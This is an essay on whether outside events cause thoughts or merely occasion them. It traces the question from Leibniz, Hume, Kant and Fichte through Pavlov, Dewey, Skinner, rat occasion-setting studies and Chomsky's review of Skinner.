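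To explain the timing, Leibniz supposed that God had arranged a harmony between all substances in advance. He compared the soul and the body to two clocks that always agree. One clock might act on the other, a workman might keep adjusting them, which was how he saw Malebranche's God, or someone might have made them so well that each keeps perfect time alone. The prearranged harmony solves the problem of coordination that the medieval theories left open. But God has to fit every perception in every mind to everything else that will ever happen, and we could not tell from experience whether he had done so or whether things act on one another.

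The harmony also changes what the but-for test shows. In Leibniz's system, the husband's soul produces both the sound of the question and his reply from its own earlier states, and would do so even if his wife did not exist. Yet if she had been going to stay silent, God would have created a different soul in her husband's place. Leibniz therefore allowed that one substance has an "ideal" influence on another, because God took each into account when he planned the rest. In this sense, even for Leibniz, her question makes a difference to what her husband thinks.

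The French philosopher Pierre Bayle objected to Leibniz's theory with the example of a dog. He could understand how a hungry dog enjoying its bread feels pain when someone hits it with a stick, but not how its soul would pass from pleasure to pain at that moment by itself, even if no one had hit it. Leibniz answered that the pain grew out of perceptions the soul already had, too faint for the dog to notice, of the man behind it getting ready to strike. This answer is consistent, but the only reason to believe the dog had perceptions of a man it had neither seen nor heard is that Leibniz's theory requires them.

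The dog's pain is spontaneous in Leibniz's sense, but he did not count it as free. He held that an act is free only if the agent also understands what he is choosing and the choice is not absolutely necessary.

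## Hume's objection and the answers of Reid, Kant and Fichte

Malebranche and Leibniz disagreed about what produces a thought, but both assumed that producing something involves more than regularly coming before it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume denied that anyone knows what else it involves. In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connection*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he concluded that there is no essential difference between causes and occasions.

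### Hume looks for the power

Hume held that every simple idea copies an earlier impression, meaning a sensation or feeling. To find out what people mean by the "power" of a cause, he looked for the impression that this idea copies. Someone who watches one billiard ball strike another sees that the balls touch and that one moves before the other, but sees nothing that forces the second ball to move. Watching more collisions adds nothing to the balls, since a collision today has no influence on one a year ago, but it leads the watcher to expect the second ball to move as soon as he sees the first strike it. Hume concluded that our idea of necessity copies this felt expectation, and that we mistake it for something in the balls.

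Hume then defined a cause as an object that comes before another and is next to it, where all objects like the first stand in the same relation to objects like the second. He added in a further definition that the idea of the one leads the mind to the idea of the other. It follows, he argued, that an occasion is a real cause if it is constantly conjoined with what follows it. If it is not, it is "no relation at all", and nobody can argue anything from it. Hume also rejected the distinction between a cause that produces its effect and a cause without which the effect would not occur. By this reasoning, Aveling's light would be either a cause of his writing or unrelated to it.

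The dilemma threatens the strong claim, which denies the occasion any causal power. In a later chapter Hume considered the usual argument that matter can't cause thought because dividing or moving it only rearranges it. He answered with the example of a lever that has a pound weight at each end. Nothing we find in the weights explains why their distance from the centre should make them move, any more than why it should make them think. If we could rule out a cause whenever we failed to see the connection, we would have to conclude that nothing causes anything. Yet levers do move, and everyone notices that the state of their body changes their thoughts. Hume concluded that motion causes thought, in the only sense we can give the word "cause".

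Someone who still holds the strong claim might reply that there may be more to causation than we can understand. Hume's readers disagree about whether he allowed this. Kail, in *Hume on Efficient Causation*, contrasts an "immodest" reading, on which causation is only regularity, with a "modest" one, on which regularity is all we can grasp of it. Millican (2021), in *Hume on Causation and Causal Powers*, argues that Hume essentially reduced causation to regularity and thought it an objective matter whether one thing causes another. Even the modest reading gives the strong claim little help, because if nobody can understand these hidden powers, nobody has grounds to say that the husband's mind has one and his wife's voice does not.

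### Questions that do not always get the same answer

The other half of the dilemma is less convincing. The wife's question about the door is not constantly conjoined with any one reply, since her husband sometimes says yes, sometimes jokes and sometimes says nothing. On a strict reading, the question then has no relation to his reply that would support an inference. But she can reasonably expect to hear something about the door more often when she asks than when she doesn't.

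Hume had an answer to this. As Millican shows, he believed that earlier conditions completely determine every event, and that apparent irregularities usually come from hidden causes working against one another. The reply would then be constantly conjoined with a whole situation, including the husband's mood and what he remembers of leaving the house, and the question would be only part of the cause. Hume also wrote that some conjunctions are more constant than others, even between bodies, but that they don't involve different kinds of necessity. His system is therefore compatible with the weak claim.

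But it gives the mind no special way of causing things. Some philosophers had said that we get the idea of power from our own will, because we feel ourselves moving our limbs and directing our thoughts. Hume replied that we learn only by experience what the will can do, including how far it can control our thoughts. A man can usually think of his front door when he wants to, but he can't always stop thinking about it. On Hume's view, the husband's wish to be funny would be a cause of the joke in the same sense as his wife's question.

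### Mill and the missing sentinel

A century after Hume, John Stuart Mill attacked the habit of singling out one condition as the cause. In *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), he gave the example of a man who eats a certain dish and dies. People say that the dish killed him, but others might eat it safely, so his death also depended on his constitution and state of health. In Mill's view, the real cause is all these conditions together. We pick out the eating because it came last and no further condition was needed for him to die.

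We do not always call the last condition the cause. We can say that a stone sinks in water because the earth attracts it, or because it is heavier than the water it displaces. We say that an enemy surprised an army because the sentinel was off his post, although his absence did not create the enemy or put the soldiers to sleep. Mill called this way of choosing "capricious" and thought that it depends on what we want to emphasise. If a psychologist called the wife's question the cause of her husband's reply, and a philosopher called it a mere occasion and the husband's mind the cause, they would be choosing different conditions from the same list.

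This is another reason to reject the strong claim, since nothing justifies leaving the question off the list. It also counts against some versions of the weak claim. People who accept that the question was one cause among several often add that the husband contributed more. But Mill thought that no condition is more closely related to the effect than any other. When a chairman's casting vote decides a motion, he noted, we may hold the chairman responsible, but we don't believe that his vote did more than anyone else's on the winning side.

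One can still make sense of the larger share. If ten husbands hear the same question and reply differently, the differences come from the husbands. If one husband hears ten different questions, most of the differences in his replies may come from the questions. So two conditions can be equally necessary to a reply and yet explain different things about it. Later theorists have proposed ways of measuring such shares, but the result always depends on which alternatives one compares. The husbands' share will look larger if they are strangers than if they are brothers, because strangers differ more.

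Mill also described causes that work by preparing something. Someone who mixes sulphur, charcoal and nitre in the right way gives the mixture the property of exploding when the other conditions occur, but does not cause an explosion. He thought that education works mainly like this, by giving a mind properties that show later. The husband's years of marriage may have prepared him to make jokes about burglars. If so, they are part of what explains his reply besides the question, though the same kind of explanation applies to gunpowder.

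Mill himself drew the parallel with lifeless things. He thought the distinction between an agent, which acts, and a patient, which is acted upon, was only verbal. When a teacher instructs a pupil, everything already in the pupil's mind helps or hinders the teacher. When the earth attracts a falling stone, the stone also attracts the earth. In his view, all the positive conditions of an event are equally active. Mill therefore agreed with Aquinas that the pupil is active, but for a reason that also makes the stone active. Anyone who thinks a mind acts in some way that a stone does not needs a different notion of acting.

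### Reid on the power to do otherwise

Thomas Reid was a Scottish critic of Hume. His best-known objection, as Kail reports it, is that night has always come before day, so by Hume's definition night should be the cause of day. Mill answered that a causal sequence must also be unconditional. If the sun stayed above the horizon, there would be day without any night before it, so night is not the cause. This is a good answer, but it only improves the definition of a regularity. Reid's deeper objection was that no regularity of any kind amounts to an action.

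Reid agreed with Hume that we don't feel power. In *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), he described a man who becomes paralysed in his sleep and doesn't know that he has lost the power of speech until he wakes and tries to speak. Hume had used a similar example, but he concluded that we have no idea of power beyond what regular experience gives us. Reid concluded instead that some ideas do not come from sensation or inner feeling. He thought we know a power through what it can do, much as a librarian can know a book he has never opened as the tenth on a certain shelf.

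Reid's evidence that we have this idea came from ordinary life. Every child who can tell hitting from being hit has the notions of acting and being acted on, and Reid claimed that every language has active and passive verbs to express the difference. He also pointed out that people deliberate, make promises and give orders. Someone who promises to lock the door believes it is in his power to do so, and someone who tells him to lock it assumes the same.

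Reid held that only beings with understanding, will and power over that will are agents, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*. An agent can produce an action or refrain from it, and which happens is up to the agent. In *On the Liberty of Moral Agents*, Reid defined liberty as a power over what one wills, so a man who does what he wants is not free if something involuntary made him want it.

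The evidence from grammar is weak. People say that a river carved a valley, though rivers have no will. Reid thought such phrases survived from a time when people believed that rivers and winds were alive, but grammar that preserves that mistake could also preserve one about people. The evidence from promises and orders is better, because we could hardly give these up. It shows that we treat one another as having a power to act or refrain, and that we mean something by this besides regular sequence. We could still be wrong that anyone has this power, just as the paralysed man in Reid's own example wrongly believed that he could speak until he tried.

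On Reid's view, the wife was an agent but her question was not. He compared motives to advice, which can influence a person without taking away his power to decide. If only agents are causes in the full sense, then her question was merely an occasion, as the strong claim requires. But the hammer that strikes the knee is not an agent either. Reid thought that the laws of nature also need some agent to carry them out, and Kail suggests that this leads him to a version of occasionalism. Since neither the question nor the hammer has any active power, the difference between the reply and the kick must be that the husband was able not to answer, while the patient cannot help kicking when the doctor taps his knee.

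It is hard to find out whether the husband has this ability in Reid's sense. On other evenings she asked the same question and he said nothing. Hume would answer that the husband was tired on those evenings, or the traffic was worse, and that in exactly the same state he would always do the same thing. Reid would deny this, but no one can put the husband back in that state to test it.

### Kant on what experience begins

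Immanuel Kant wrote that Hume had woken him from a "dogmatic slumber". He agreed with Hume that nobody ever sees a necessary connection, but he did not think habit could explain our idea of one. In his example, someone notices that a stone gets warm when the sun shines on it. If he says instead that the sun warms the stone, he claims that the warmth follows from the sunshine by a rule, which should hold for everyone and not just for him. Kant argued that the concept of a cause, which makes this difference, comes from the understanding.

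In the introduction to the second edition of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787), Kant granted that all our knowledge begins with experience, since nothing else could set our minds to work. But he said this did not mean that all of it comes from experience. Even what we know about the warm stone could combine what we receive through the senses with what our own faculty of knowledge supplies when sense impressions prompt it. Kant therefore accepted that thought has occasions, and later in the book he called impressions the "occasional causes" of our concepts. Locke had tried to trace how experience leads people to form general concepts. Kant thought this useful but said it could not establish our right to apply concepts such as cause to what we experience.

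Kant took this contrast between a fact and a right from the lawyers of his time. A family can explain how it came to live in a house without showing that it owns the house. Similarly, a psychologist could list every experience that led a child to talk about causes without settling whether the child is right that the sun warms the stone. Kant tried to show that we have a right to use the concept of cause because without it we could not experience an objective order of events.

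In 1790 Kant replied to Johann August Eberhard, a follower of Leibniz who claimed that Leibniz had already said whatever was true in Kant's book. Kant wrote that he accepted no inborn ideas. He held that we acquire the concept of cause, but not from outside. He called this "original acquisition", another legal term, which describes how a fisherman comes to own a fish that belonged to nobody. The concept does not exist until impressions set the mind working and the mind produces it by its own operation. Only the ground of this operation is inborn, and it determines the form our concepts take.

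La Forge might have mocked this "ground" too, but Kant said more about it than Descartes did about his inborn faculty. Kant tried to derive the basic concepts from the forms that judgements can take. The concept of cause, for example, corresponds to judgements of the form "if this, then that". A critic can doubt that his list of forms is complete, or that each form yields the concept he paired with it, but these claims are definite enough to examine.

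Kant's view fits the weak claim better than the strong one. Without the senses, no one would think of a warm stone, and the sensation helps determine whether the thought is about warmth or cold. He could even accept Hume's conclusion that an occasion which regularly precedes a concept is one of its causes, since he was mainly concerned with what entitles us to use the concept.

### Judging by rules

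Kant called the senses receptive and the understanding spontaneous, meaning that the understanding produces representations itself. He also described it as a faculty of rules. The husband's answer that the door is locked can illustrate this, since he might reach it in two ways. His wife's question might bring back the click of the key, and the click might bring a feeling of reassurance and the word "yes". Or he might judge that the door is locked because he heard the click and the lock clicks only when the bolt has gone in. In that case he has used a rule, and if his wife reminds him that the lock has been clicking without catching since Tuesday, he ought to take his answer back. The feeling of reassurance might or might not fade when she says this, but it would not have been a mistake about how locks work.

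So a judgement can be correct or incorrect by a rule, and the person who makes it is responsible for it. This gives a better account of what a mind might do besides respond than Leibniz's spontaneity does. The pain of Bayle's dog was spontaneous in Leibniz's sense, but the dog had not judged anything.

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars asked how much this shows in a 1970 lecture titled with a phrase from Kant, "...this I or he or it (the thing) which thinks...". Sellars worried that the spontaneity we find in thinking might be only relative. A thinking mechanism could need some input to set it going, and then combine and judge that input according to its own dispositions. Such a mechanism would contribute a great deal to its thoughts, but it would not begin anything by itself. Philosophers have since raised a similar question about language models.

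Kant himself had seen the danger in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where he discussed Leibniz's view that the soul is a spiritual machine. He said that such a soul's freedom would be no better than that of a turnspit, a device that keeps a roast turning by itself once wound up. The objection applies even if the soul is driven by ideas rather than metal springs.

Kant gave one reply in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he argued that someone who is judging cannot think that something other than his reason is directing him. If the husband came to believe that he said "locked" only because of her tone of voice, he would no longer regard it as his judgement and would have to consider the matter again. This seems right about what it is like to judge, but it concerns how a thinker must regard himself, and Sellars's mechanism might be unable to regard itself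 in any other way. The argument also overlooks the possibility that a thinker's reason is part of how the causes work. The husband can believe that hearing the click caused his judgement and still accept it, because hearing the click is also a good reason for it.

If so, relative spontaneity may be enough for many purposes. A person who checks a reason and changes his answer when the reason fails does more than a knee does in a reflex, even if his wife's question prompted his thinking. Relative spontaneity would not satisfy Kant, who thought that moral responsibility requires the power to begin a series of events without an earlier cause. He based his belief in that power on the moral law rather than on anything we can know about how we think.

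### Fichte and being called upon

Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who began as a follower of Kant, thought that a person first becomes aware of this freedom because someone else calls on him to use it. In section 3 of *Foundations of Natural Right* (1796), he described a problem with how self-consciousness could begin. To be aware of myself as free, I have to find myself acting on some object. But I must perceive an object before I can act on it, and Fichte held that I could not perceive it without some earlier awareness of my own activity. That earlier awareness would need an earlier object, and so on without end.

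Fichte's solution was the summons (*Aufforderung*), an object that already refers to the subject's free action. When someone says to a child "Come here" or "Which one do you want?", the child finds something in the world that is about what she could do. Fichte argued that a summons can come only from a rational being, because whoever makes it must have the concept of a free agent and intend to address one. He concluded that human beings become human only among other human beings, and that bringing up children consists in summoning them to act freely.

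A summons differs from a push. A man who is pushed hard enough goes through a door whether or not he understands what is going on. If someone instead says "After you", he must understand the words for them to work as intended. He can then go through or insist that the other person go first. Even if he deliberately stands still, he has used the freedom the speaker appealed to. Making the invitation clearer doesn't reduce his choice, as pushing harder would. The wife's question is a summons in this sense, and her husband's silence can be an answer to it.

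A shout can work both as a push and as a summons. If a woman cries "Stop!" as a man drives towards a cyclist, the sound may make him jump before he understands that she is telling him to stop. He may brake because he understood her, or because his foot hit the pedal when he jumped. Nobody could tell which happened from the noise alone.

Fichte said that the person who receives a summons should determine himself as a result of it, and that the summons does not necessitate what he does. The summons could still cause something. A man who knows English can't hear "Did you lock the door?" and decide not to understand it. He can ignore the question, but by then he has already understood it. The most natural account is that the question causes him to understand it but leaves him several possible replies.

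Fichte might answer that understanding is something the mind does. That is often true when a listener has to work at a difficult sentence, but even then the words determine much of what he comes to think. If the speaker had said "window" instead of "door", the listener would have understood something else. So Fichte's example counts against the strong claim. It supports a version of the weak claim in which the outer event helps to cause one thought, the understanding of a request, but does not determine what the person does about it.

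Fichte's account of how self-consciousness begins is also circular. To recognise a summons as a summons, a child must already have some idea of what it is to act freely, but she is supposed to get this idea from the summons. One way out is to suppose that she becomes self-conscious gradually. Parents talk to a baby and wait for an answer long before she can give one, and they treat her noises as replies until some of them are. On this account, many early summonses work partly as stimuli, through a tone of voice or a smile, and the child comes to understand them later.

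Fichte also had to say who summoned the first human beings, since they had no human parents to bring them up. He answered that a spirit must have taken care of them, and referred his readers to Genesis, which he called an old and venerable document. A gradual beginning would also avoid the problem, if creatures that only half understood one another could have raised children who understood a little more.

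Fichte's inference that a summons comes from a rational being is less secure. If a parrot in the back of the car has learned to say "Did you lock the door?", the husband may drive home to check. He has understood the words and decided what to do, as he would have if his wife had spoken, although the parrot did not mean to ask him anything.

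## Stimulus and response in psychology

Fichte had no way to test whether a child hears "Come here" as a summons or only as a noise. By the end of the nineteenth century, many psychologists wanted explanations of behaviour that they could test, and their best model was the reflex. In a reflex such as the knee's kick, a signal travels from sense organ to muscle along a path that physiologists called a reflex arc. Psychologists hoped to explain all other human and animal behaviour as combinations of these arcs.

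### New reflexes from old ones

The knee's reflex is inborn, so it is a poor model for anything a person has to learn. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov showed how a dog could acquire a new reflex. A dog salivates when it has food in its mouth. Pavlov made a sound shortly before feeding the dog, and after enough repetitions it salivated at the sound alone. If he then kept making the sound without food, the dog gradually stopped salivating, which psychologists call extinction. Davis (1964) describes another of Pavlov's procedures, the method of contrasts, in which he trained a dog to respond to one stimulus and then presented a second one without food. If the dog came to salivate only at the first, Pavlov knew it could tell them apart.

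The American psychologist John B. Watson wanted to explain human behaviour in the same way. In 1913 he called on psychologists to stop asking people about their inner experience and to study only what an observer can see. He wanted them to predict the response from the stimulus, and to work out the stimulus from the response. In 1920 he and Rosalie Rayner reported an experiment on a baby called Albert, who at first was not afraid of a white rat. They struck a steel bar behind his head when he reached for the rat, and after they had done this seven times, he cried at the sight of the rat alone. Watson thought that even thinking was mostly speech too faint for anyone else to hear.

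One frightened baby is weak evidence for a theory of thought. Pavlov's evidence was much stronger. He measured how much saliva a dog produced, and could predict it from the sound and the dog's training. But his dogs were in harness, in a quiet room with few distractions. A dog that hears the same sound while chasing a cat may not salivate. Pavlov's method also attached an old response to a new stimulus, so it could explain why a dog salivates at a sound, but not how a man makes a joke he has never made before, or why the joke fits his wife's question.

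### Dewey's child and candle

In 1896, before either man had applied the reflex to learning, the American philosopher John Dewey argued in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* that psychologists had misunderstood even simple cases. In his example, taken from William James, a child sees a candle, reaches for the flame, burns his fingers and pulls his hand back. On the usual account, this is two reflexes in a row, with the light as the stimulus for reaching and the burn as the stimulus for pulling back.

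Dewey replied that the process begins with the child looking, not with the light. The child's eye and head movements help determine what he sees. He keeps looking while he reaches, because the sight of the flame guides his hand. The doctor's tap is over by the time the leg kicks, but the child responds to the light throughout the reach, and his own movements keep it in view. Dewey therefore thought the path was a circuit, not an arc.

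After the burn, the child sees the candle as a light that will hurt if he touches it. Dewey argued that the child learns this only because the pain belongs to the same activity as the looking and reaching. If the burn were a separate event with its own response, the child would pull his hand away, which he could already do, and would learn nothing about candles. A follower of Pavlov could answer that the light has simply become a new stimulus for pulling back, as the sound became a new stimulus for salivating. That may explain why the child avoids the candle, but not how he steered his hand towards it the first time.

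In one version of Dewey's example, the child has reached for bright lights before. Sometimes he enjoyed playing with them, sometimes he found something good to eat, and sometimes he burned himself. When he sees another bright light, he hesitates, because he can't decide whether to reach until he knows what sort of light it is, so he looks more closely. Dewey concluded that the stimulus is "something to be discovered". An observer could measure the light's brightness without knowing whether the child took it for a toy or a danger. The child examines the light because it suggests incompatible things, as Plato's three fingers do.

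What a person is doing also affects how he experiences a sound. Dewey pointed out that a noise is a different experience for someone reading a book, hunting, keeping watch on a lonely night or doing a chemical experiment. Similarly, a husband who is already wondering whether he locked the door hears the question about it differently from one who thinks his wife is finding fault with him.

Dewey went too far when he claimed that a person can become conscious of a sound only if hearing was already part of what they were doing, since a loud enough bang will interrupt any reader. A defender of the reflex model could accept most of what he said, add the child's earlier activity to the list of conditions, and predict from the whole list that the child will reach for the light. But she could no longer predict this from the light alone, and would have to find out what the child was doing before she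 could say what the stimulus was.

None of this implies that a mind acts without causes. Dewey complained that the reflex model left psychologists to trace each movement either to pressure from the environment or to an "unaccountable spontaneous variation" inside the soul or the organism. He rejected both, so his criticism supports the weak claim. The light was one cause of the child's reach, and its effect depended on what the child was already doing.

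### Skinner's occasions

Skinner, the best-known behaviourist after Watson, was not a simple stimulus-response theorist, though people often take him for one. As Macmillan's *Operant Conditioning* notes, he agreed with Watson that psychologists should study behaviour without referring to mental events, but did not think that all behaviour was made up of reflexes. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; online edition, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), he distinguished behaviour that a stimulus elicits from behaviour that an animal emits.

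A tap on the knee elicits a kick. But when Skinner wanted a pigeon to stretch its neck, he had to wait until it did so and then give it food. The pigeon then stretched its neck more often. He called the food a reinforcement, and said that in such cases we can find no stimulus that produces the movement every time it occurs.

Next he gave the pigeon food for stretching only while a signal light was on. Eventually it stretched only when the light was on. To someone who walked in at this point, the light would seem to raise the pigeon's neck much as the hammer raises the leg. Skinner thought that this was a mistake, because a description of what the pigeon had learned needs three terms:

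- the discriminative stimulus, which is the light;
- the response, which is stretching the neck;
- the reinforcement, which is the food that follows the response when the light is on.

Skinner called the light "the occasion upon which" food follows the response. The light makes the pigeon more likely to stretch its neck, but it doesn't elicit the movement. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extract from *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, he wrote that such a stimulus "does not act as a goad".

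A small child learns to use a telephone in the same way. At first she may pick it up and talk into it at any time. Later she does so only when it has been ringing, because that is the only time she hears a voice. Skinner gave a similar account of how a child learns that "81" is the right thing to say to "9 × 9", and of how we learn to call a chair a chair.

Skinner's best example is a hungry guest whose host says, "Won't you come to dinner?" The guest's mouth waters, which is a conditioned reflex. He may also walk to the table and sit down, but this is harder to predict. He may say he isn't hungry. If the host has kept him waiting too long, he may take revenge by asking to wash his hands and staying out of the room for a long time. Skinner explained all of this by the guest's past and his present state. Coming to the table has usually brought him food, annoying people has sometimes had the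 effect he wanted, and he has or hasn't eaten recently.

Skinner's distinction between occasions and eliciting stimuli is therefore a version of the weak claim. He explained the guest's response to the invitation by hunger and the history of reinforcement, where other people would cite the guest's will. He believed that a psychologist who knew and arranged all these conditions could make the guest come to the table as surely as the doctor makes the leg kick. The invitation seems less coercive than the tap only because the other causes are harder to see.

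This also led Skinner to disagree with Reid about what a person can do. Skinner wrote that to ask whether a man can turn a handspring is only to ask whether there are circumstances in which he will. By this test, the husband could have kept quiet when his wife asked about the door, because he had kept quiet on other evenings.

Skinner thought it was useless to explain the guest's behavior by his will, because we would still have to predict what his will would do. La Forge had made much the same complaint about the expulsive faculty, and the complaint is fair if "he wanted to" is all anyone can say. But Skinner's own explanation of the guest is not much better. He had arranged the pigeon's history himself, whereas he had to infer from the guest's long hand-washing that the guest had once learned how to annoy people. Chomsky later made a similar objection to Skinner's account of language.

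The history of reinforcement also can't replace the mind entirely. The guest's earlier dinners are over, so they can affect him tonight only if they left some lasting change in him. Someone who calls this change part of his mind can agree with Skinner about everything that happens in the dining room, and disagree only about whether it helps to describe the change in terms of what the guest believes and wants. I think it does, at least for now, because we often know what a guest wants and hardly ever know how he came to want it.

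### A light that changes what a tone does

Skinner's light only made a response more likely. In 1981 the psychologists Ross and Holland reported a case in which a light also changed the effect of another stimulus. Suppose the couple in the car pass a police van outside a neighbour's house a minute before she asks about the door. The husband may now give a serious answer instead of a joke, because the van has changed how he takes her question.

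In the main version of the experiment, a rat got food after a tone only if a light had come on shortly before. The rat didn't have to do anything to get the food. Fraser and Holland (2019), in *Occasion Setting*, explain that a rat could learn this task in different ways. It might learn that the light means food and ignore the tone. It might treat the light and tone as a single signal. Or it might learn that the tone means food, but only after the light. An experimenter who recorded only whether the rat expected food couldn't tell these three apart.

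Ross and Holland could tell which stimulus a rat connected with food because rats behave differently when they expect food from a light than when they expect it from a tone. When a light has come to mean food, the rat rears up on its hind legs and then stands still with its head in the food cup. When a tone has, the rat startles and then makes short, quick jerks of the head.

When the light and the tone came on together, the rats reared and stood at the food cup, which meant they were responding to the light. When the light came first, the rats reared at the light and then jerked their heads at the tone. They did nothing when the tone came without the light. Ross and Holland concluded that the light had "set the occasion" for responding to the tone. They got the corresponding result when they put a tone first, and the rats reared at the light that followed it.

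Holland (1986), in *Temporal determinants of occasion setting in feature-positive discriminations*, repeated the experiment with 32 rats and varied the timing. For one group, a light came on for five seconds, and after a five-second gap a sound played for five seconds, ending as the food arrived. For another group, the light and sound came on together for fifteen seconds. An observer watched videotapes and noted what each rat was doing every 1.25 seconds.

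Over the first fifteen sessions, the rats in the group with the gap jerked their heads in a median of 32 per cent of observations during the sound when it followed the light. In the group with no gap, the figure was 3 per cent. The rats in that group still learned the task, but they learned to rely on the light. By the end of training, they reared in 37 per cent of observations when the light and sound came together and in only 4 per cent when the sound came alone.

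Holland checked whether the light alone made the rats jerk their heads a little later by turning it on and leaving out the sound. In the group with the gap, the rats jerked their heads in only 1 per cent of the observations at the time when the sound would have come. He also tried the lights with a clicking noise that he had separately paired with food. The lights did not increase the head jerks at the clicks, and often reduced them, so the light was not just making the rats more excitable.

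But a light that Holland had trained with one sound did have some effect on another sound, if that sound had its own light. In a later test, rats from the same group jerked their heads in 33 per cent of the observations with the original pairs and 13 per cent with the mixed ones. Holland had not expected this, because his theory was that a light affects only the connection it was trained with. He suggested that the rats might have confused the two lights.

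### Taking away what the light predicts

If the rats respond to the light and tone only because the light means food, they should stop after extinction, in which the light comes on many times without food. Fraser and Holland report that they do stop if the light and tone always came on together in training. If the light came first, the rats stop rearing at the light but still jerk their heads at the tone that follows it. This makes sense, because a rat that sees the light with no tone after it learns nothing about what happens when there is a tone.

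The same light can even have two opposite effects. In another set of experiments, food followed the tone except when the light had come first. Holland then paired the light with food. The rats came to expect food when they saw the light, but the light still reduced their response to the tone. So what a rat expects from one stimulus is separate from how that stimulus changes what the rat expects from another.

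These experiments do not support the strong claim, because the light made a difference to what the rat did. But the experiments do give "occasion" a definite, testable meaning. The light determined whether the rat responded to the tone, and the tone determined the form of the response. Mill would still have counted both among the conditions of the head jerk, but he would have had to add that they contribute in different ways.

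An occasion in this sense can also motivate behavior. In *Occasion setters attain incentive motivational value* (2019), rats worked harder to turn on a stimulus that set the occasion for a food signal than to turn on the food signal itself. This fits Kreyche's remark that an occasion can work as an inducement.

### How far the finding reaches

However, Fraser and Holland mention some experiments in which the first stimulus did lose its influence after extinction. Bond (2022), in *Occasion Setting-Like Behavior in a Two-Response Feature-Positive Discrimination*, found something like occasion setting when the stimuli were presented together but not when one came first, the reverse of the usual pattern.

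Psychologists also disagree about the explanation. Vogel, Matamala and Ramírez distinguish the view that one stimulus modulates the effect of another from a rival "configural" view, on which the animal learns about the combination as a single signal. Fraser and Holland argue that the configural view is hard to reconcile with the evidence on timing and similarity. A gap between the light and the tone should make it harder to combine the two, but in most of the experiments with rats it strengthened occasion setting. The rats also learned more slowly with similar stimuli than with a light and a tone, although similar stimuli should be easier to combine.

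Part of the trouble is the term "occasion setter", which, as Rosas points out in *What Does Studying Occasion Setting Mean?*, researchers have used for a procedure, for what animals do in it and for a theory of why they do it. A psychologist could therefore report occasion setting because she used the right sequence of lights and tones, without showing that the light changed the tone's effect. Leising, Nerz and colleagues, in their 2025 review *Are You Studying Occasion Setting?*, recommend a test for whether it did. They also think occasion setting may be common outside the experiments where psychologists have usually looked for it, for example in how animals find their way around. A reply, *Occasion setting in humans*, reports that most people tested learned something like it, though individuals differed a great deal.

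Skinner had connected occasions with voluntary behaviour and eliciting stimuli with reflexes. The rats do not fit this scheme. They got the food whether or not they jerked their heads, and the head jerk was a conditioned response of the kind Pavlov studied. Yet it had an occasion, in the sense that the light determined whether the tone would produce it. So even if the wife's question only set the occasion for her husband's reply, it would not follow that his reply was voluntary.

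It also would not follow that the husband had thought about it. A rat might ask itself whether the light was a good reason to expect food after the tone, but nothing it did in these experiments requires that. Leising and colleagues cite demonstrations of occasion setting in invertebrates, which are even less likely to ask themselves such a question. The husband's correction of his own first answer is better evidence that he was reflecting.

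## Chomsky's argument that speech is prompted but not caused by its setting

Skinner believed the methods he had used on pigeons would also explain how people talk. The linguist Noam Chomsky became the best-known critic of this belief. He later traced his own view to Descartes, who had proposed a way to tell a human being from a machine built to look like one.

### Two tests for a mind

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes imagined a machine that asks what a person wants when touched in one place and cries out that it is being hurt when touched in another. He thought a craftsman could build this, but he didn't think any machine could arrange its words in different ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. He reasoned that a machine needs a separate arrangement of its parts for each thing it does, and that nobody could fit enough arrangements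 into one machine to deal with everything that happens in life.

The reason given for the test is a bad one, because a pocket calculator can add two numbers that nobody has added before without having a separate part for each sum. But the test may still be good, since adding numbers is very different from holding a conversation.

Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes, extended the test in 1668. As Carchidi quotes him, he would accept that other bodies were like him if they made signs that were unrelated to their own state but agreed with the signs he made to express his thoughts. They would also have to give him new ideas related to what he already had in mind, and there would have to be a "great sequel" between their signs and his. A parrot that says "Did you lock the door?" might fool him for a moment, but if he answers that he did and that the spare key is under the geranium, the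 parrot will not ask whether the key is safe there.

Descartes and Cordemoy wanted to find out who has a soul. Chomsky adopted their observations as a description of how people ordinarily speak, which any theory of language has to be consistent with.

### What people say about a painting

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner aimed to predict and control what people say by observing and changing their physical surroundings. He held, for example, that when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response, much as a signal light controls the movement of a pigeon's neck.

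In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), Chomsky pointed out that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" might instead have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, or asked, "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner could only answer that a different property of the painting controlled each remark. A psychologist would then have to hear the remark before he could identify the stimulus, which would be the painting's Dutchness if the viewer said "Dutch" and its angle if he said "Tilted". Because a painting has as many properties as there are ways to describe it, the psychologist could always find one that fit, and no remark could prove him wrong. Chomsky concluded that such stimuli are no longer part of the outside world and have been "driven back into the organism".

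Skinner could have avoided this by counting something as a stimulus only if a law relates it to a response. His experiments with animals met that standard. But Chomsky replied that hardly anything people say has been shown to meet it, so most speech would not count as a response at all. If Skinner instead counted everything that reaches the senses as a stimulus and everything a person does as a response, he would have to admit that nobody had shown that behaviour follows laws.

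Chomsky also objected to Skinner's claim that a proper noun is a response under the control of a particular person or thing. He had often said "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without ever having been in the presence of either, and people are no more likely to say a friend's full name when the friend is standing in front of them. He thought Skinner's "control" was only a misleading word for referring to something.

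Chomsky made the same complaint about the strength of a response, which Skinner measured partly by its speed, loudness and repetition. By that measure, the best way to show admiration for someone's painting would be to shriek "Beautiful!" at once, and then again. A visitor who looks at it in silence and then murmurs the word may please the owner just as much. Skinner also wrote that a writer can be reinforced by readers who live centuries later. Since those readers cannot affect the writer while he is writing, Chomsky took this to mean only that the writer hopes people will read his books.

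This is a strong argument against Skinner's explanation of the word "Dutch", but it does not show that the painting had no effect. A gallery could hang the same painting straight on some days and crooked on others, and record what visitors say. If more of them mention the angle when the painting is crooked, the angle was one cause of what they said, and the gallery will have identified it without waiting for any particular visitor to speak. Chomsky allowed that one can sometimes control which property a person responds to, though only in highly artificial cases.

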